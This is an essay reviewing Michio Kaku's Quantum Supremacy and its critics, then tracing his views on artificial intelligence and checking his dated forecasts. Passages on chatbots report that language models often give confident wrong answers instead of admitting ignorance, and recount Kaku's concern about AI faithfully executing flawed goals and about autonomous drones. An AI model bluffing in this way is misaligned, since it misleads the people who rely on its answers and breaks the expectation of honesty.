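*Calculating the future* (Greenbaum and Gerstein, 2023), published in *Science* on 12 May, was the most prominent favorable review. Mark Gerstein is a computational biologist at Yale University, and Dov Greenbaum works on law and technology at Reichman University in Israel. In passages reproduced by the bookseller City Lights, they write that Kaku "expertly describes and rectifies common misconceptions about quantum computing" and praise his metaphors. Publicity quotations favor the book, but there is little ambiguity in that sentence. Kirkus Reviews (2023) called the book informative and highly entertaining.

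*Publishers Weekly* called Kaku's *Quantum Supremacy* (2023) "a rare misfire for Kaku". The reviewer found the explanations hard to follow and complained that Kaku describes a problem such as hunger at length, then simply guesses that more computing power might solve it. The review also quotes his claim that quantum computers are "100 trillion times faster than an ordinary supercomputer". The figure probably comes from a 2020 Chinese experiment that compared a light-based quantum machine with a supercomputer on one highly specialized task, and it does not apply to quantum computers in general.

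The harshest review came from Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who specializes in quantum computing and writes a widely read blog about it. In *Book Review*, posted there on 19 May 2023, he called *Quantum Supremacy* the worst book on the subject he had ever encountered and quoted the passages he objected to.

Two of the disputed claims concern the power of quantum computers. Kaku repeats without qualification the estimate that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years to do Sycamore's task, although IBM had argued in 2019 that one could do it in two and a half days, and later methods were faster still. Aaronson allows that some quantum advantage remains, depending on how one measures it. Kaku also writes that quantum computers can tackle problems that digital computers could never solve, even with infinite time. This is wrong in principle, because quantum computers change how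 long a calculation takes but not what is computable. An ordinary computer can store all 2ⁿ amplitudes of an n-qubit system and calculate how they change. For Sycamore's 53 qubits there are about nine quadrillion amplitudes, a huge but finite number.

Aaronson objects most to Kaku's error about the maze, because Kaku never explains that a measurement gives only one outcome. The reviews in *Science* and on the blog contradict each other on this point, and Aaronson is right. The idea that a quantum computer simply tries every answer at once is probably the most common misconception about quantum computing, and Kaku repeats it on his second page.

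Kaku also claims that quantum computers could in principle break all known codes. Shor's method threatens the most widely used kinds of public-key encryption, but cryptographers have designed other kinds to resist quantum attack. Some of these rely on hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). By 2023, researchers had tried for more than 20 years to find a quantum method of breaking them, without success. This does not prove that they are safe, but it is a good reason not to claim that all codes could be broken. Kaku mentions such alternatives once and dismisses them as hard to implement, although programmers had already implemented them. The mistake matters because companies and governments have to decide whether to change their encryption. It also spreads easily, as when the Kirkus reviewer told readers that quantum computing could make every computer security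 measure effectively obsolete.

The last error is mathematical. Kaku writes that the time an ordinary computer needs to factor a number *N* grows like *e* to the power *N*. But even the simplest method, dividing by every number up to the square root, takes only about √*N* steps. For *N* equal to a trillion, that is a million divisions, while Kaku's formula gives a number with more than 400 billion digits. Kaku seems to have confused the number with how many digits it has. He also doesn't mention the much faster classical methods that codebreakers use.

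Aaronson thought the book's errors were less serious than its lack of any way to tell good applications from bad ones. In his view, quantum simulation could plausibly speed up chemistry, if it beats the best classical methods, but most promises about optimization and machine learning are wishful thinking. Kaku treats all these applications alike and explains no quantum algorithm that would let a reader tell them apart. This criticism is more damaging because the applications fill two thirds of the book, while an editor could quickly correct the factoring formula.

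Other critics also objected to the applications Kaku proposed. James Sanders, in *Guest Post*, for the trade site The Quantum Insider, criticized his suggestions that quantum computers might let people live forever digitally, or prevent pandemics by analyzing the mood of online text, which ordinary computers already do efficiently. Srinath Perur made a similar point in *Quantum hyperbole* (2023), published in Shaastra, a magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Kaku imagines indoor sensors that feed data to quantum computers to detect the next pandemic, and Perur saw no reason for that system to use a quantum computer. He was kinder about the history, and noted that Kaku does mention the challenges and limitations, although his excitement makes them easy to overlook. Clegg gave the book three stars in the review *Quantum Supremacy*, which points out that demonstrations of supremacy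 so far had involved narrow tasks with no practical use.

Kaku does not seem to have replied in print. Posts from December 2023 to May 2026 on the *quantum supremacy* page of his official website promote his appearances on *60 Minutes*, Fox Business and the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, but none addresses the errors. Quantum computers have yet to deliver what he promised. Scientific American's *Quantum computing is reaching its make-or-break moment* reports that experts doubt the popular claim that quantum computing will supercharge artificial intelligence.

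### Kaku as a popularizer

The best argument for Kaku is that he reaches many people. Aaronson conceded that one appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast must have brought Kaku a far larger audience than Aaronson had found in two decades of explaining quantum computing. Some scientists also admire Kaku's writing. In a review quoted in Literary Hub's *The Future of Humanity*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank credited him with "knowing which science fiction ideas are worth following" and with starting from current science.

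Defenders can add that simplifying a subject always loses some accuracy. Aaronson had made part of this case himself in his essay *What makes quantum computing so hard to explain*, where he wrote that the subject would be hard to explain briefly and honestly without mathematics even if nobody had an incentive to exaggerate. But this difficulty is a better excuse for a rough metaphor than for a false claim about encryption. Aaronson also pointed to a popular YouTube video on quantum computers and codes that got nearly everything right, so it is possible to reach a large audience without these mistakes.

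A commenter on Aaronson's blog argued that books like Kaku's bring money and jobs to the field even if they are inaccurate. Aaronson answered that, in his experience, inflated claims mostly attract money to the weakest work and crowd out serious research, though neither he nor the commenter offered figures.

The main charge against Kaku is that he writes with equal confidence about subjects he knows well and subjects he does not. Readers have little chance of noticing the difference, because his credentials in physics are real. One reader thanked Aaronson for his review, saying he had liked some of Kaku's other books and was inclined to trust someone of Kaku's stature. Aaronson noticed that the acknowledgments in *Quantum Supremacy* name many famous physicists but no living quantum computing researcher, and any such researcher could have caught the errors on the first two pages.

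Kaku told The A.V. Club that science fiction often inspires future scientists, citing Edwin Hubble, who read Jules Verne as a boy and gave up law for astronomy. Kaku's own books may well have inspired some teenagers in the same way, but nobody seems to have measured how many, and individual accounts differ. One blog commenter, who had once planned to become a physicist, recalled losing interest on finding that real science was nothing like the version in such books. Aaronson, however, read *Hyperspace* as a teenager and liked it a lot.

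## Kaku's views on artificial intelligence, 1997 to 2026

Artificial intelligence, like quantum computing, lies outside Kaku's research. He has written and talked about it since the 1990s, mostly by interviewing specialists and explaining their work. His basic view has changed little. He thinks that computers calculate very fast but understand nothing, and that robots will threaten to replace people only when they are far more capable, probably late in this century.

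### The forecasts in *Visions*

Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists for *Visions* (1997) and divided the future of computing into three periods. He predicted that up to 2020, chips would become as cheap as scrap paper and people would talk to their appliances, but robots would still follow scripts or be controlled remotely. Between 2020 and 2050, robots might gain common sense, understand human language and learn from their mistakes, if engineers found a replacement for the silicon chip. The first robots with some self-awareness would come after 2050.

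Kaku saw computers' lack of common sense as the main obstacle. He wrote that they were "glorified adding machines" that lacked knowledge every child has. A computer told that Susan and Jane are twins and that Susan is twenty could not work out Jane's age, because nobody had told it that twins age at the same rate. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat was trying to solve this by writing down the rules of common sense. His project, Cyc, began in 1984 and had about 10 million statements after ten years, such as "When it rains, people get wet." Lenat needed three months to get Cyc to understand two sentences about Napoleon's death and Wellington's sadness.

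Kaku also described a rival approach, in which machines learn from experience. Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a six-legged robot that learned to walk by trial and error. Kaku listed neural networks, programs loosely modeled on brain cells, among the ideas behind this approach. He expected the approach to merge with rule-writing around the middle of the 21st century. Today's chatbots are neural networks that learned from examples, so *Visions* fairly described the method that later succeeded.

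The book's discussion of AI's dangers has held up best. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had proposed three laws requiring robots to avoid harming people, obey them, and protect themselves, in that order of priority. Kaku replied that a robot could still threaten humanity by faithfully carrying out flawed orders. He compared such a robot to the Soviet bureaucracy, which followed a single instruction, to catch up with the West in the arms race, until the economy collapsed. He wanted fail-safe mechanisms and suggested that "perhaps a new branch of AI will have to be created" to keep AI under control. Such a field now exists, usually called AI safety or AI alignment, and badly specified goals are one of its central problems. Few popular writers took the concern so seriously in 1997, though Kaku did not originate it and quoted AI researchers such as Daniel Crevier and Hans Moravec at length.

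He was more dismissive in *Technological Notes*, an article he wrote for The Independent around the time of the *Visions* paperback. Some AI researchers were predicting that robots would surpass human intelligence by 2050. Kaku answered that silicon chips would reach their limits by 2020 and that the rover then on Mars was less intelligent than a cockroach. He told readers not to expect robot butlers or maids by 2050.

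### Insects, monkeys and drones

*Physics of the Future* (2011) gave a later timetable. Kaku had met ASIMO, a humanoid robot made by Honda, and learned that its lifelike gestures were scripted. According to SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, one of its inventors privately admitted that it had the intelligence of an insect. Kaku expected programs to give medical and legal advice by 2030, and shape-changing robots and robotic surgeons to appear between 2030 and 2070. According to Noguera's *Reading Notes, 9/9*, he expected conscious machines and machines more intelligent than people only toward 2100.

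In *The Future of the Mind* (2014), Kaku proposed a way to rank minds. He defined consciousness as using feedback loops to build a model of the world in order to reach a goal. A thermostat, with one loop, ranks lowest. Reptiles model their surroundings in space, social animals also model their relations with each other, and humans also model the future. The ranking gave some theoretical support to his habit of comparing machines with animals, but a definition based on feedback loops does not show that a machine with enough of them would feel anything.

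RSNA's *Daily Bulletin 2017* (2017) reports that Kaku described three weaknesses of robots to radiologists at the 2017 annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. He said robots could see lines and squares but not recognize a table, did not know that water is wet unless someone programmed it in, and could not handle human interactions such as arguing a legal case. The first claim was already out of date, because neural networks had been recognizing everyday objects in photographs with good accuracy since about 2012, and researchers were applying the same methods to medical scans.

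A year later, in an interview for Creighton's *Powerful predictions for the future from a leading physicist* (2018), Kaku said that "the only immediate danger is automatic killing machines." A person still approved each drone strike, but he expected future drones to recognize the human form and have permission to fire. A short circuit, he warned, might then leave one shooting at people regardless of instructions. He was not worried about superintelligent robots because he thought they were another hundred years away. He expected robots to first become as smart as a mouse, then a rat, a cat, a dog and, near the end of the century, a monkey, when they might become dangerous and even replace humans.

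Kaku's concern about weapons goes back to *Visions* and fits his campaigning against nuclear arms. In the book he warned that nuclear war would move so fast that governments might hand the decision to a computer. One of his examples was the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in the Persian Gulf in 1988, killing 290 people. Investigators found that the ship's computer had correctly shown the airliner climbing while the crew believed it was descending. This weakens the example, because people misreading machines under pressure is a real danger but a different one from a drone that chooses its own targets.

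### Chatbots and a change of tone

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Kaku gave his best-known response on 13 August 2023, in an interview with CNN's Fareed Zakaria while promoting *Quantum Supremacy*. He called chatbots "glorified tape recorders" that take snippets of what people have written on the web, splice them together and pass them off as their own. He added that chatbots could not tell true from false, and that this "has to be put in by a human." He still expected them to benefit society and raise productivity, and he thought the public's fear of them was misguided. *Top physicist says chatbots are just 'glorified tape recorders'* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that Kaku saw the excitement as media sensationalism that could overshadow quantum computing.

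He sounded less relaxed on Fox News in December 2025. A summary on the *Artificial Intelligence* page of his official website describes AI as "a double-edged sword, equal parts threat and opportunity", with ethical dilemmas that people must address.

Kaku's fullest recent statement on AI, and apparently his latest substantial one, came on 21 May 2026 in *The Diary of a CEO*, a podcast hosted by the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett. Shortform's *World-Renowned Physicist* (2026) lists pattern recognition "versus true creativity" among its topics. Kaku said that robots were still at the level of insects and would become dangerous once they were as smart as monkeys. He thought that AI models only rearranged what already existed and that real creativity was several decades off. He counted AI among the ways humanity might destroy itself, but expected people to merge with machines in the long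 run.

Most of this was familiar. The insect comparison dates from the 1990s and the monkey threshold from 2018 at the latest, and "tape recorders" is an update of "adding machines". Merging with machines is also an old theme. *Visions* has a chapter on cyborgs, and the law professor Glenn Reynolds, in a review quoted in Foresight Institute's *Physicist and television host sees future for nanotechnology and AI*, summed up the 2011 book as "Embrace the machine." Kaku's opinion of what the models can do stayed low, but after 2023 he put more emphasis on risk. He went from calling the public's fear misguided to naming AI as a possible cause of self-destruction, which brought him back to roughly the position of *Visions*.

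### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given some text, the network calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A token's probability is *e* to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all tokens. Suppose the text so far is "Water is" and, for simplicity, only three words can follow.

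| Next word | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| wet | 5 | 148.4 | 86.7% |
| cold | 3 | 20.1 | 11.7% |
| dry | 1 | 2.7 | 1.6% |

The program picks a word, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next word. A long answer takes thousands of these rounds.

The scores depend on billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. During training, a computer shows the network real text with the next token hidden, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to make the actual token more probable. After many repetitions the network predicts well, which requires it to learn grammar, facts and some patterns of reasoning. Developers then train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as correct solutions to math problems.

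The network learns from text that water is wet, so nobody has to program that in. It also picks up the ages of twins and most of the other common sense that Lenat's team was entering by hand. Kaku had expected the need to program common sense to hold up AI until at least 2020, and he was still describing this obstacle to radiologists in 2017.

The tape recorder is also a poor comparison because the network does not store the web and splice pieces of it together. It can, however, memorize passages that appear often in its training text, and many chatbots can look up web pages while they answer. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, and a training text of 100 trillion tokens contains at most 10¹⁴ of them. Most long sentences a model writes are therefore new, although they can easily express old ideas.

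### Do models only rearrange what exists?

Kaku's claim about creativity is really about ideas. When he made it on the podcast, Bartlett objected that people also rearrange what they have learned. Kaku answered with the example of Isaac Newton.

Newton is a good example for Kaku's side. No earlier book contained the law of gravitation, and nobody could have produced it by rearranging sentences. But Newton also started from existing material, including Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's work on falling bodies, and he said he had stood on the shoulders of giants. The example shows that some rearrangements are too original to be called rearrangements, but not that a machine cannot make them.

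On 26 October 2026, five months after the podcast, OpenAI released a proof that was a much harder case for Kaku to explain. The proof, produced by AI and checked by computer, showed that the quantum version of pure Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists have used Yang–Mills theory to describe the strong nuclear force since the 1970s, but nobody had proved this. The pure theory contains only the carriers of the force. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The question is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The other half, showing that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still open in late November.

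A model could not have copied this proof, because it did not exist yet. If the proof counts as "rearranging", so does nearly all of mathematics. Two points still support Kaku. First, the committee's report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), criticizes OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Second, the proof is new mathematics about a known theory, whereas Newton found new laws of nature. It therefore does not refute Kaku's statement in *Visions* that "computers cannot create new scientific theories".

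However, Newton is a very high standard. Kaku's own best work, done with Kikkawa, applied second quantization, a standard method, to Mandelstam's existing picture of strings. This was original physics by any normal measure, but it would count as rearrangement under the test Kaku applies to AI. His forecast that creativity is several decades off can be right only if creativity means something very few scientists ever achieve.

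### True and false

Kaku's second claim, that a human has to supply the difference between true and false, is partly right. Training a model to predict text rewards likely text, and a popular myth can be more likely than the truth. Later training reduces this problem, and people design that training and judge many of the answers.

Language models still often make things up. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A model could get a low rate by often refusing to answer. Even so, the wide range shows that bluffing is not a fixed property of language models. Anyone who relies for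 facts on a model with a high rate should take Kaku's warning seriously.

The claim fails in mathematics. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from the steps before it by the rules of logic. People wrote those rules, and people have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. The computer then separates valid steps from invalid ones by itself, and an AI system can use the results to correct its own work. Similarly, a program can run tests on code and report which ones fail. Most questions about history or medicine have no such checker, so people still have to settle what is true, though they do not have to enter it fact by fact.

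### Robots as a measure of AI

Kaku usually argues from the limits of robots to the limits of AI as a whole, reasoning that if the best robot is at the level of an insect, AI has a long way to go. But in *Visions* he had explained why this does not follow, quoting a saying among AI researchers: "It's easier to simulate a geologist than a five-year-old." Sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while evolution has had almost no time to shape arithmetic, so people find walking easy and long multiplication hard. The reverse is true for computers, and the system that produced the Yang–Mills proof did not need the physical skills that robots lack.

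The gap also has a practical cause. Language models can learn from an enormous supply of written text, while robot builders have no comparable record of how it feels to grip a cup or fold a shirt. Robots also have to react immediately, and their mistakes can break things.

The insect comparison is also little help in judging how close AI is to any particular ability, because it has not changed as computers gained new ones. Kaku put machines at or below the level of insects in the 1990s, in 2011 and again in 2026, although in the meantime computers learned to recognize faces, hold conversations and drive taxis through city traffic.

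People who waited for a monkey-like robot before taking precautions would miss the dangers that Kaku has described most convincingly. The killer drone he warns about only needs to recognize a human shape and fire, which is far less than a monkey can do. In *Visions* he also worried about computers that control money, power grids and nuclear weapons, and such computers don't need robot bodies.

### The forecasts checked

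On the podcast, Kaku also said that none of his predictions had proved false. Several of them had dates, so they can be checked.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists decode the complete human genome | 1997 | 2005 | Largely correct: the main project finished in 2003 |
| The age of silicon chips ends | 1997 | About 2020 | Wrong |
| A car that "pretty much drives itself" | 2011 | 2019 | Late, and only partly fulfilled |

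Kaku's forecast that silicon would give out in 2020 is the clearest failure. He was right that shrinking transistors would become much harder, but engineers kept improving silicon chips by changing the shape of the transistors and running many calculations in parallel. In the Independent article he estimated that the brain handles 500 trillion bytes per second and that chips would match this around 2050, if progress could continue. Nvidia's H100, a silicon chip from 2022, performs nearly a quadrillion simple neural-network operations per second. Operations and bytes are different measures, so this does not show that the chip equals a brain.

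In April 2011, while discussing *Physics of the Future* on Democracy Now!, Kaku predicted that Google would perfect the driverless car within eight years. By 2019 Google's sister company Waymo was carrying passengers around Phoenix, Arizona, mostly with a safety driver on board, and nobody could buy a driverless car. Driverless taxis have since spread to more cities. In 2018 Kaku went further and suggested that "traffic accidents" and "traffic jams" would become archaic terms as driverless cars arrived over the following decade. About two years of that decade remain, and the forecast looks very unlikely to come true.

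Some of his predictions were too cautious. In the Independent article he expected that by 2050 people would talk to computers in "a highly stylised and simple English". By 2023, chatbots could follow ordinary English, including slang and spelling mistakes. In *Visions* he also listed programming among the jobs that would flourish, because he thought nobody could computerize the writing of software. Language models now routinely write software.

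Kaku did much better on daily life. *Visions* includes a story set during a week in 2020, in which an assistant called Molly answers spoken requests, steers the reader around traffic, matches people for dates and puts their faces into *Casablanca*. Enfascination's *The Future*, a blog post that reprints the story, concludes that "he did pretty well." That is fair for Molly, but less so for the doctor in the same story who removes a few hundred cancer cells with "smart molecules". Kaku explained that prototypes of many of these inventions already existed in laboratories, which probably explains much of his success.

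He had argued in *Visions* that his forecasts would be more accurate than earlier ones because they reflected a consensus among scientists. *Forecaster fails to detect any clouds*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, answered that forecasters had tried pooling expert opinion decades earlier and that it had proved no more reliable than other methods. The silicon forecast supports the reviewer, since Kaku presented it as what scientists expected. But he also told readers in 1997 to treat his dates only as guidelines and to expect "embarrassing gaps", and that warning describes his record better than what he told Bartlett.
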